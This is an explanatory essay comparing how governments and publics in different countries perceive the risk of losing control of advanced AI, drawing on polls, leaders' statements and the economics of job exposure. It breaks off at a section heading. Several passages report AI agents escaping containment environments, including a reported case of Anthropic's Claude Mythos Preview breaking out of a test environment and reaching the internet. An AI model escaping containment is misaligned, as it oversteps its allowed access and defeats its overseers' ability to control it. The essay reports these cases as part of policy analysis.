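# Why countries differ in how much they fear losing control of advanced AI

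## What differs between countries, and how it is measured

Governments and publics disagree about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is, and in particular about whether it could escape human control. By late 2026 the disagreement had reached national leaders. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, US President Donald Trump called AI "almost completely good" and opposed any "globalist regulation" of it, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The same day, Chinese President Xi Jinping told Trump that their two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Eleven days later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that the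 world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

All three leaders were talking about much the same AI models. There are at least nine competing explanations for why they reacted so differently, and the question remains open. Before testing those explanations, we need to be clear about what varies between countries and whose beliefs are at issue.

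### Loss of control and its neighbours

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Two widely used definitions come close to this one, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes both. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". A model that nobody could reliably switch off would meet the Code's definition even if it behaved perfectly, while the Report's definition requires a system already operating outside anyone's control. Two governments that expect the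 same future could therefore report different levels of worry if one used the Code's definition and the other used the Report's.

Other writers define loss of control more broadly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as setting goals and reaching them, so people can lose some of it to ordinary AI, and could have done so long ago. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's distinction between active and passive loss of control. In the active form, systems work around or against human oversight. In the passive form, people hand important decisions to machines because competition pushes them to or because they trust the output. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed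 existing definitions for *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), found no consensus that policymakers could use, and proposed a severity scale. Its three levels are "deviation", where the harm stays below national consequences, "bounded" loss of control, which is severe but can still be contained, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent.

Job loss and misuse are different worries from loss of control. AI can cause job loss while doing exactly what employers ask, and in misuse the system obeys someone with bad aims. Politicians often conflate these worries. In September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that coming models would permit hacking on a new scale and would soon be in the hands of adversaries, which is misuse. She then cited AI agents that had escaped the environments built to contain them, which is much closer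 to loss of control. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports both passages. A researcher who classified the speech as "concerned about AI" would miss the difference between them.

General unease is the hardest of these to separate from the others, because polls pick it up so easily. Pollsters often ask whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI. People who fear losing their jobs, people who fear a machine takeover and people who just dislike chatbots will all answer "concerned". A high national figure is therefore weak evidence that people fear losing control of AI.

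Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Since 2026, however, the Trump administration has used "superintelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. When Trump praises superintelligence, he is praising the whole industry, including chatbots. Comparing countries by how often officials use the word will therefore give meaningless results for the United States.

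### Whose belief?

A sentence such as "Britain fears AI" can refer to the British public, British experts or the British government, and these groups can disagree.

A government's position is a poor proxy for public opinion. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that in July 2023, after pollsters had presented arguments for each option, 41% of US voters preferred international regulation of AI and 24% preferred national regulation. Trump's position in Shenzhen was the opposite of what the 41% wanted, though the poll predates his second term and so doesn't measure what voters thought in 2026.

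Experts and government in the United States expressed different views of the danger within a single week. Three days after Trump's speech, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published an essay in which he found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over an AI a thousand times smarter than people. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* sets his essay beside Trump's remarks. Wang is hardly neutral, since he runs AI development at a company with a large stake in the outcome, but he is an expert, and his stated view of the danger is far darker than Trump's.

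Britain is a looser example of a gap between the public and experts. In a 2023 survey cited by Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 59% of respondents thought that humans would still mainly do their own job in thirty years. In November 2026 the directors of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months" (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The poll was taken three years before the letter and was about jobs, but the two groups still seem to expect very different futures.

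Even a single government can be too coarse a unit to measure, because its members can differ. Nine days before Trump's speech, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in New York that he expected American and Chinese officials to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the remarks. Based on Bessent's remarks alone, a reader would place Washington much closer to London.

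### Perceived risk and stated concern

Perceived risk is how likely and how bad a person or government believes a harm to be, whatever the true risk. Stated concern is what that person or government says about the harm. Researchers want to explain perceived risk but can mostly observe only stated concern.

Public attitudes are hard to measure, largely because of problems with surveys. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) stress that what people think about a subject differs from what they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. Small changes in terminology can also change the answers a great deal. They describe the Global South as starkly underrepresented in their database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Claims about public opinion in Europe and North America therefore rest on far more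 evidence than claims about most of the world.

A government's public statements may not match its actual level of concern. A leader may voice alarm to gain influence over a treaty, or keep quiet to avoid frightening investors. Burnham's handling of his advisers' letter partly illustrates this gap. The letter's central judgement was that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, but the advisers said they were "highly uncertain" about this. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham read that caveat aloud to a parliamentary committee. His office's press release kept the warning about a tipping point but left out the words "highly uncertain". A foreign analyst who read only the release would think the British government was more certain of the danger than its own specialists were.

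Omissions can mislead in the other direction. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA, no written statement after the talks included this. The agreement also concerns only who takes decisions in war, and would do nothing about a system that resisted being switched off.

What a leader emphasizes can also depend on the audience. Xi stressed safety when speaking to Trump. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he had focused on access to AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He may well hold both concerns. Translation adds ambiguity, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", and an English translator has to pick one.

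One partial remedy is to look at what governments pay for. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That difference fits the two leaders' speeches. Actions do not always match speeches so closely. Help Net Security noted that von der Leyen's response to the hacking threat she described consisted of partnerships and a meeting. Budgets are also an imperfect measure, since a government may fund an institute for prestige or underfund one because it dislikes public spending in general.

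### Where governments stood in late 2026

The table gives stated concern, with all the limits just described.

| Government | Position | Occasion and source |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes international regulation; accepts that AI has "bad elements" to manage | Trump at APEC, 19 November; ANI |
| China | AI must always remain under human control; wants coordination with the US on safety risks | Xi to Trump, 19 November; Xinhua |
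| United Kingdom | Humans must always retain control; seeks a G20 agreement in 2027 | Burnham in Parliament, 30 November; Prime Minister's Office |
| European Union | Development of frontier AI, and of self-improving models above all, should slow down | Von der Leyen in the European Parliament, 16 September; Help Net Security |
| India | Signed a US-led declaration on secure technology and supply chains | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November; ANI |
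| Japan | Signed the same declaration | As for India |
| Gulf states | Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed it; Saudi Arabia is not among the listed signatories | As for India |

The last three rows show which governments are working with the United States on chips and infrastructure, but they are almost no evidence of how much India, Japan or the United Arab Emirates fears losing control of AI. Britain also signed the San Francisco Declaration, two weeks before Burnham's warning, so a government can sign it and still be alarmed.

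Among the other four, the United States differs most from the rest. China's wording is close to Britain's, so the countries don't divide neatly into democracies and autocracies. But similar wording need not mean similar fear. Von der Leyen herself used the language of human control again in a later video message, as caleaeuropeana.ro's *Von der Leyen* (2026) reports, but there it sounded like social policy because she paired it with new skills for workers and a fair spread of AI's benefits.

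### What an explanation has to do

A good explanation has to fit both the timing and the pattern across countries, including the cases that are hard to explain. Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since he took office in July, and a country's culture does not change between July and November. If a slow-changing trait is the cause, something faster must have triggered the recent growth in concern.

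An explanation must also show how the cause leads to the belief. National wealth, for instance, could only affect fear indirectly, through a series of events connecting a high average income to a particular voter's worry or minister's speech, and researchers can check each step.

The evidence makes all this harder in two ways, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose there are two countries of 100 people each, a rich country A and a poor country B, and a survey asks everyone whether they fear losing control of AI.

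| | Well-off people who fear it | Poorer people who fear it | Everyone who fears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40 of 80 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 54 of 100 |
| Country B | 2 of 20 (10%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 26 of 100 |

Within each country, the well-off are less afraid than the poor by 20 percentage points, although a reader who looked only at the right-hand column would conclude that prosperity makes people afraid. Inferring individuals' reasons from national averages in this way is called the ecological fallacy, and it can get even the direction of an effect wrong. If B had A's mix of rich and poor, and each group kept its present level of fear, the number of fearful people in B would fall from 26 to 14.

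Suppose that A is more fearful because its newspapers report AI researchers' warnings every week and B's never do, which adds 40 points to the fear of rich and poor people alike. Wealth and press coverage then occur together, so comparing the two national averages cannot separate their effects, a problem called confounding. A third country, as rich as A but with press coverage like B's, would help a great deal. But if A has such newspapers *because* it is rich, then wealth is part of the explanation, since it leads to the coverage that raises fear.

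Real countries are harder to compare than those in this example because they differ in dozens of ways at once. The table of governments has seven rows, three of them nearly empty, which is too few for any statistical method to separate the nine explanations. Researchers have to rely instead on changes over time, well-chosen pairs of countries, and evidence about the routes themselves.

These are the nine explanations:

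- People in rich countries may see AI as a threat to what they already have, and people in poorer ones as a way to get it.
- Distance from the leading laboratories may matter, because a state that hosts the companies at the capability frontier (the level reached by the most capable models at a given time) learns about the dangers, and earns the profits, before anyone else.
- Officials elsewhere may hear warnings as ladder-kicking, the charge that a country which has climbed to the top urges restraint on others so that they cannot follow.
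- Films, novels and religious ideas may have taught some societies to expect rebellious machines and others to expect helpful ones.
- Some states regulate by the precautionary principle, under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm, while others lean towards the proactionary principle, which makes freedom to innovate the default and counts the cost of blocking a technology.
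- Chinese leaders may discount the danger out of developmentalism, the doctrine that economic and technological growth is the state's first task and the basis of its security.
- Authoritarian rulers put regime security first, meaning their own hold on power as distinct from the safety of the country, and may assume that a state able to control its citizens can control its machines.
- The AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders and advocates who work on catastrophic risk from AI, is strong in some countries and barely present in others.
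- Concern may travel between countries through an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and a policy aim, and on whose knowledge governments rely.

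## National wealth and exposure to job loss

People in rich countries tend to worry about AI more than people in poorer ones do, and the obvious explanation is economic. An insurance clerk in Toronto might lose their salary to AI, while a farmer in western Kenya has no office job to lose and might get decent medical advice from it. If stakes like these drive opinion, culture and politics need not explain much of the difference. The economic explanation fits fears about jobs quite well, but it is much harder to say whether it also fits the fear of losing control of AI, because pollsters have rarely asked about that in many countries at once.

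### Who has more to lose

The best numbers for the economic view come from the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), which announced its *World Development Report 2026*. The bank's economists estimate that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, puts 14.2% of existing jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, against 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. Their estimates of the share of jobs that AI could make meaningfully more productive are nearly the same for both groups, according to NDTV's *Why India Has Less To Fear From AI*.

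| Countries | Jobs at risk of automation | Jobs AI could make more productive | Jobs improved for each job at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low- and middle-income | 4.5% | 16.2% | 3.6 |
| High-income | 14.2% | 18.7% | 1.3 |

The last column, calculated by simple division, provides the strongest argument for the economic view. Based on these estimates alone, someone in a poorer country would have good reason to be more optimistic about AI than someone in a rich one.

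Much of the difference in exposure comes from office work. The World Bank and the International Labour Organization (ILO) studied 135 countries with about two-thirds of the world's employment and found exposure highest in advanced economies, especially in clerical and professional jobs, according to Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides*. Another study, covering 25 countries with 3.5 billion people, rated workers' jobs by how far AI could perform them. It also found jobs in low-income countries less exposed, according to the World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*.

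These figures give less support to the claim that poorer countries have more to *gain*, because AI could improve a slightly smaller share of jobs there than in rich countries. The case for larger gains has to rest on AI providing services that people currently lack. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, argues in remarks quoted by NDTV that small, cheap AI tools could bring better medical care, schooling, courts and farming advice to millions of people.

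Even the advantage on jobs may be smaller than it looks. The ILO and World Bank study describes a "small buffer, big bottlenecks" problem in developing countries, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Workers whose jobs AI could automate are often already online and can be displaced quickly, while those it could help often lack reliable internet, so their gains come late or never. A call-centre employee in Lahore could lose their job well before a village clinic gets diagnostic software. If people in poorer countries are very hopeful about AI, the study doesn't fully support their optimism.

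### What the polls found

The most careful comparison by income comes from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It surveyed 41,113 adults in 35 countries between February and May 2026 and took its US figures from two other surveys. It used the World Bank's income groups to compare 18 high-income countries with 18 middle-income ones. The figures below are medians, the midpoint of each group's national results, so Sri Lanka counts as much as India.

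| Answer | High-income countries | Middle-income countries | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the next 20 years | 55% | 36% | +19 |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% | +13 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 40% | 31% | +9 |
| More excited than concerned | 14% | 13% | +1 |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% | +23 |
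| Have heard nothing at all about AI | 9% | 28% | −19 |

Fears about jobs and inequality broadly rise with gross domestic product (GDP) per head, as the economic view predicts. People in Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, which are among the poorest countries in the survey, are less likely to expect job losses than people in Australia and the United States, though Singapore is an outlier. In the United States, 46% of people expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, compared with 13% in Colombia.

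Pew found that general concern about AI follows GDP per head much less closely than fear of job loss does. On Pew's evidence, people in middle-income countries are less worried than people in rich ones but not clearly more hopeful, since excitement hardly differs between the two groups.

Other pollsters did find more hope outside the rich world. Ipsos, a French polling company, surveys 32 countries for its yearly AI Monitor. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to feel nervous. Economic hope may be behind the excitement. *AI Monitor 2026* (2026) notes that in the excited countries, excitement correlates strongly with the belief that AI will improve the national economy.

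The largest gap on jobs appears in a survey of more than 61,000 people in 32 countries by the Future Investment Initiative (FII) Institute, a Saudi foundation. In the Global North, 70% of respondents disagreed that AI will create more quality jobs than it destroys, compared with 43% in the Global South (The National, 2026). Gallup's poll of 37 countries is consistent with this but less detailed. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern overall but that worry is high in Western countries.

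Differences in wording probably explain part of the disagreement between Pew and the other surveys. Pew reports whether people feel more concerned or more excited, and many respondents in both groups of countries said they felt both. Ipsos reports excitement and nervousness separately and finds that the same people often feel both. A Brazilian who is equally excited and nervous would count towards excitement in the Ipsos figures but not towards the 13% whom Pew reports as more excited than concerned.

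### Where the wealth pattern breaks down

In July and August 2025, the opinion research firm GlobeScan asked 31,960 people online in 33 markets how serious a global problem "the dangers of artificial intelligence" are. It published results for Gen Z, the youngest adults. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* gives the share who chose "very serious": 40% in India and the United States, 39% in Indonesia and South Africa, and 34% in Kenya and Australia. At the low end, the share was 18% in France and Sweden, 16% in the Netherlands, 13% in Italy and China, and 12% in Japan and Thailand.

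GlobeScan's figures for India and Indonesia matter more here than its headline contrast between the United States and China. Twenty-six of GlobeScan's markets also appear in Pew's lists of high- and middle-income countries. The median share of Gen Z calling the dangers very serious is 22.5% in the 14 high-income markets and 29.5% in the 12 middle-income ones.

That reversal deserves some caution because the sample averages about 970 people per market and Gen Z is only part of it, so differences of a few points between two countries mean little. But comparing only young people also reduces the effect of age differences between countries. This matters because poorer countries have younger populations, and young people take to AI more readily. In an Ipsos survey, 68% of Gen Z workers said AI had saved them time in the past year, against 46% of baby boomers. Some of the hope that pollsters attribute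 to poverty may therefore be due to youth. In GlobeScan's figures, which hold age roughly constant, people in poorer countries no longer appear calmer.

An older survey also complicates the link between national income and worry about AI. In 2019 the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, ran its World Risk Poll with 154,195 people in 142 countries, a much wider reach than any of the 2026 polls described here. It found considerable worry about AI in Latin America, which is mostly middle-income, but Ipsos now places the region among the hopeful ones. The two polls used different questions, so opinion may have changed less than the results suggest. If it did change, national income is very unlikely to be the cause, because it changes slowly.

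National wealth is also hard to separate from region and language. Gallup describes its worried countries as Western, and Ipsos contrasts Europe and North America with an Asia that includes wealthy countries. The FII Institute found that 66% of people in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Morocco combined expect AI to create more quality jobs than it destroys, compared with 27% in Europe, although Saudi Arabia is a high-income country. Language may matter too. Net trust in AI averages about +50 points in Africa, South America and Asia, and distrust is "almost entirely concentrated" in the rich English-speaking countries, according to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026). If wealth alone produced distrust, distrust should be just as common in rich countries where people speak Japanese or German.

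Trust in government is another possible explanation. People in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several of these surveys. Many of the rich countries are also democracies, so differences in political system could also explain much of the same data.

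Wealth explains governments' attitudes least well. The United States is richer per head than Britain and far richer than China, yet Trump is the least alarmed of the three leaders, and Xi and Burnham describe human control in similar terms.

### Richer people inside each country

The economic view is about people's stakes, so it should also apply within countries, where those with the most to lose should be the most worried. The evidence on income mostly suggests the opposite. Across the Ipsos countries, 70% of workers on higher incomes said that AI had saved them time in the past year, compared with 60% on middle incomes and 54% on low incomes. Saving time doesn't necessarily make people feel safe, but *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) cites more direct evidence from a 2020 American analysis, in which support for AI rose with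 income, and a Spanish survey, in which people on lower incomes were more opposed.

People in rich countries tend to be more wary of AI, even though richer individuals in these studies are less wary, much as in the invented countries A and B. A defender of the economic view can reply that income is a crude measure of exposure to job loss. A senior lawyer and a filing clerk both work in offices, but AI may make the lawyer more productive and the clerk redundant. That reply is fair, but it means the economic view should be tested using occupation, for which GDP per head is a poor proxy.

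Rice and Wu also estimated how much of the variation in opinion lies between countries, by reanalysing a telephone survey that Pew ran between December 2019 and March 2020 with 32,330 adults in 20 economies, from India and Brazil to Sweden and Japan. Respondents said whether AI had been mostly good or bad for society. The share answering "good" ranged from 43.4% to 84.5% across the economies, with a mean of 65.0%. The economy a person lived in explained only 5% to 7% of the variance in answers.

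Even if differences between countries account for only 5 to 7% of the variance in answers, the gaps between countries can be sizeable. When 65% of people give one answer out of two, the total variance is 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. Between 5 and 7% of that is 0.011 to 0.016, and the square root is 0.11 to 0.13, so a typical country sits roughly 11 to 13 percentage points from the average. These differences are real and worth explaining, though two people from the same country can easily disagree more than the averages of two countries do.

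What people expect for society also differs from what they expect for themselves. Britain is a rich country with plenty of office jobs, and its public is apprehensive about AI. Yet only 22% of Britons expect AI to replace them in their job within five years, compared with an average of 35% across the 32 countries surveyed, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. If personal exposure drove British worry, that figure should be above average.

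In poorer countries, people who are hopeful about AI can still worry about their own income. Writing in allAfrica, researchers from Cambridge and Makerere universities and the charity Restless Development report a survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35, mainly in ten African and South Asian countries. Nearly 80% expected AI to improve education and learning, but between 32% and 50% in each of the poorer countries were concerned about its effect on their future income. In the rich countries Pew surveyed, the 55% who expect fewer jobs may mostly be thinking of other people's jobs rather than their own.

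### How the surveys distort the comparison

Differences in awareness are the most serious problem. People who have never heard of AI cannot fear it, and Pew found that they were three times as common in middle-income countries as in high-income ones. If, as an extreme case, none of them count as "more concerned than excited", then the 31% who are more concerned in middle-income countries all come from the 72% who have heard something about AI, and make up 43% of that group. In high-income countries, the equivalent figures are 40% out of 91%, or 44%. Under this assumption, the gap in general concern shrinks from nine percentage points to about one.

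The assumption is too strong, since some people give opinions on things they have never heard of, and combining medians this way is only approximate. Still, the calculation shows that awareness alone could account for the whole difference in general concern. Awareness could account for only about half of the 19-point gap on jobs, where the same calculation gives 60% in high-income countries and 50% in middle-income ones.

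If awareness explains much of the gap, the gap should shrink as news of AI spreads. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries a year earlier, and the share of people who have heard a lot about AI has since risen in seven high-income and four middle-income countries. In the African and South Asian survey, the people who used AI most were also the most worried about it in nearly every respect, especially about who owns their data and how much power AI companies have. Education or city life could lead to both heavy use and worry, so this pattern is suggestive at best.

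"Don't know" answers can also make these figures misleading. On jobs, 34% in the middle-income countries Pew surveyed said they were not sure, compared with 22% in the high-income ones. Treating the lower level of job fears in middle-income countries as confidence therefore counts many undecided people as optimists. Among those who gave an opinion, roughly 71% in high-income countries and 55% in middle-income ones expect fewer jobs, a gap of 16 points instead of the 19 found when undecided people are included. Researchers handle such answers differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Rice and Wu left out everyone who volunteered "both", "neither" or "don't know" or who refused to answer, 14.2% of the total. That is reasonable for their statistics, but it excludes the least decided people.

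Online surveys are also more biased in poorer countries. Nearly everyone in a rich country is online, so an internet panel can resemble the population, but in a poorer country it over-represents people who are young, urban and educated. Two-thirds of the respondents in the African and South Asian survey said they use AI every day, which is hardly typical of people in Sierra Leone or Uganda. Even among these respondents, more than half in every African country except Nigeria said that data costs limit their access.

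The same bias may explain an odd result in a study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) shows that people in emerging economies report more AI training and literacy than people in advanced ones, whereas Pew found that people in poorer countries have heard less about AI. Both findings can be true if the Melbourne study reached a more connected part of the population, or if people in different countries judge their own knowledge by different standards.

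Response styles are habits of answering that have little to do with the subject, and they vary between countries. Some people tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads out, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Others favour or avoid the ends of a scale. The FII Institute's statement about jobs was hopeful, so acquiescence would make a country look optimistic. GlobeScan published only the share choosing the most extreme answer, so a habit of avoiding extremes would make a country look calm, and may partly explain Japan's 12%. One remedy is to have people rank AI against other problems, which prevents them from giving every problem the same answer.

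### Does the pattern hold for loss of control?

Most of these polls measure concern about jobs, inequality or general unease, and GlobeScan's question about "dangers" is no more specific. The young Africans and South Asians in the 2026 survey mostly saw AI safety as more a matter of governance than of technology. If young Indians think the same way, the 40% in India and the 40% in the United States may be afraid of quite different things.

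Pollsters have asked few direct questions about control. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a catalogue of polls, lists 12 questions on superintelligence and loss of control, from three organisations and covering ten countries. Average agreement is 61.6%, compared with 49.2% for 13 questions on concern about extinction or catastrophe and 28.2% for five on the perceived risk of extinction. The averages come from different countries and dates, so wording alone may not explain the differences, but a 33-point spread across related subjects makes it risky to compare one country's answer to one question with another country's answer to a different question. Ten countries and three pollsters are also far too few to separate the effect of wealth from the effects of other factors that accompany it.

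The best recent survey is a 2026 poll by Public First, a London consultancy, of more than 18,000 people in eight advanced and seven emerging economies. Slightly more than one in three named the development of AI among their main worries for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that loss of human control over advanced AI was one of the most common fears, along with job displacement and misuse, and that many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

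People in richer countries were generally more negative in Public First's poll about whether AI will make society better or worse. The United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, Britain and Germany, while Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that Public First also found net sentiment in the United States fell from strongly positive to barely positive in two years. American incomes changed far too little in that time to explain the drop.

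But these rankings are about AI's overall effect on society, and neither GZERO Media nor The Next Web breaks down the fear of losing control by country. The rankings are not a reliable guide to that fear, because a Nigerian might expect AI to do a great deal of good and still worry that people will lose control of it.

Two other surveys offer less direct evidence. In the Morning Consult poll, risks to the economy and human civilisation drew less concern than misinformation, job displacement and data privacy. That seems to conflict with Public First's finding, although more people may be willing to endorse "loss of human control" because it is a milder phrase than a risk to civilisation. In the FII Institute's survey, 85% of respondents wanted a global framework of rules for AI, and demand for more human oversight was consistent in every region. This is weak evidence of a fear of losing control,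 since people can want oversight because of scams or layoffs. Still, the oversight question is the closest to one about control that has results from both rich and poor regions, and it did not show the large North–South gap that the same respondents showed on jobs.

The economic view could still explain fear of losing control of AI indirectly. Someone who expects AI to take her job may follow news about it more closely, come to distrust the companies that build it, and then find warnings about runaway systems easier to believe. If so, clerical workers should fear losing control of AI more than plumbers or farmers with the same level of education in the same country. A pollster could test this within one country by recording respondents' occupations.

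## Distance from the leading AI laboratories

A handful of companies produce most of what the world knows about advanced AI. Nearly all the companies building the most capable models have their headquarters in California, though Google DeepMind runs much of its research from London. One explanation for national differences is that people worry less about losing control of AI the further their country is from these companies. Distance here means lack of access, so London is much closer to San Francisco than Tijuana is, even though Tijuana is on the California border. The companies' employees see the strongest models first, their host governments hear about them next, and countries that only buy AI hear last.

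Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, applies this idea to China in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. She argues that while Chinese models lagged, decision makers in Beijing treated the safety of the underlying models as a remote problem and thought it was enough to regulate how companies used them. Now that Chinese models are nearing the frontier, leaders give safety more prominence in their speeches. Lu leaves open whether the change is sincere, since a country that wants to lead on AI also benefits from sounding responsible.

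### How closeness could raise concern

The simplest route is early access. A laboratory's staff work with a model for weeks or months before anyone else can, and they read test results that the company may never publish in full. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet. Anthropic then decided not to release the model to the public. Its employees had watched this happen, while nearly everyone else had to rely on the company's account.

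But the news spread quickly. By May, Mythos had put AI safety back on the agenda between the US and China, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. Governments can also arrange access to models without hosting their developers. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models from other countries.

Concern can also spread through employees who warn or resign. Someone who gives up a well-paid job to talk about danger is easier to believe than a company whose warnings also advertise the power of its products. Friends, local reporters and nearby officials may hear such doubts long before they become public, although nobody seems to have measured how much this matters. Public warnings reach other countries as easily as any other news. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, discussed AI safety privately with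 Chinese government officials in July 2025, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

Closeness to the leading laboratories may also lead people to expect AGI sooner. A researcher who has seen each model beat the last one by a wide margin can easily imagine the next few steps. Some of the difference is self-selection, because people who already expected AGI soon had more reason to take a job building it. Matt O'Shaughnessy, then at the Carnegie Endowment, warned in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023) that developers might let their own marketing influence their expectations and then pass the hype on to governments. Three years of rapid progress have weakened his case that superintelligence was speculative, but his point about how the belief spreads still holds.

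### The same danger on two timelines

Governments that agree about the danger of AGI can still differ greatly in how concerned they are, because they expect it at different times. Suppose two governments both think AGI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived. One hosts leading laboratories and puts the chance of AGI arriving within ten years at 70%, while the other is far from any laboratory and puts it at 15%.

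| | Host government | Distant government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI arrives within ten years | 70% | 15% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe from AGI within ten years | 14% | 3% |

The last row is the product of the two above it, and it is the figure a ministry would plan for. The two governments agree on how dangerous AGI would be, but the host's figure for the coming decade is nearly five times as high. The distant government would find it very hard to make up the difference by being more pessimistic, because to reach 14% on its own timeline, it would have to believe that AGI had a 93% chance of ending in catastrophe.

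Concern can also grow quickly in this model. If new evidence persuaded the distant government to raise its estimate of the chance that AGI arrives from 15% to 50%, its planned risk would rise from 3% to 10% without any change in its view of what AGI would do.

For simplicity, the example keeps the 20% fixed, but a government that expects AGI soon should probably also expect less time to make it safe, and so rate the danger higher. The example also leaves out harm from systems that fall short of AGI.

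The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Chinese industry ministry, reasoned much like the distant government in a safety report of November 2025. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, CAICT ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. It rated loss of control from AGI "medium-low priority" because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. It rated data leaks from chatbots higher, at medium priority, because they are likely even though each does little damage.

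A low probability of losing control does not by itself justify CAICT's order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data leak has a 90% chance of happening and would do 1 unit of harm, while loss of control has a 1% chance and would do 10,000. The expected harms are 0.9 and 100, so loss of control should come first. CAICT must therefore have either given extra weight to harms that officials face now or thought the chance of losing control was extremely small, and only the second is a disagreement about timelines.

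Other evidence for longer Chinese timelines is suggestive at best. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, describes the AI race as a "decade-long play" over whose technology the developing world will use, and thinks this helps explain why Beijing is willing to slow model releases. But a government could compete over infrastructure and markets in this way without expecting AGI at all. The vocabulary is also unsettled. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate on whether China is racing towards AGI, the sceptic points out that the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese-language writing.

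CAICT's ranking was also not the only view in Beijing. A month earlier, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had found growing concern about loss of control in a roadmap from the country's most influential AI standards body. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wanted the central government to have explicit power to suspend the development of systems that might threaten human survival. In February 2026, less than three months after calling the danger a medium-to-low priority, CAICT itself added tests for deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, according to a later issue of AI Safety in China.

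### How far behind is China?

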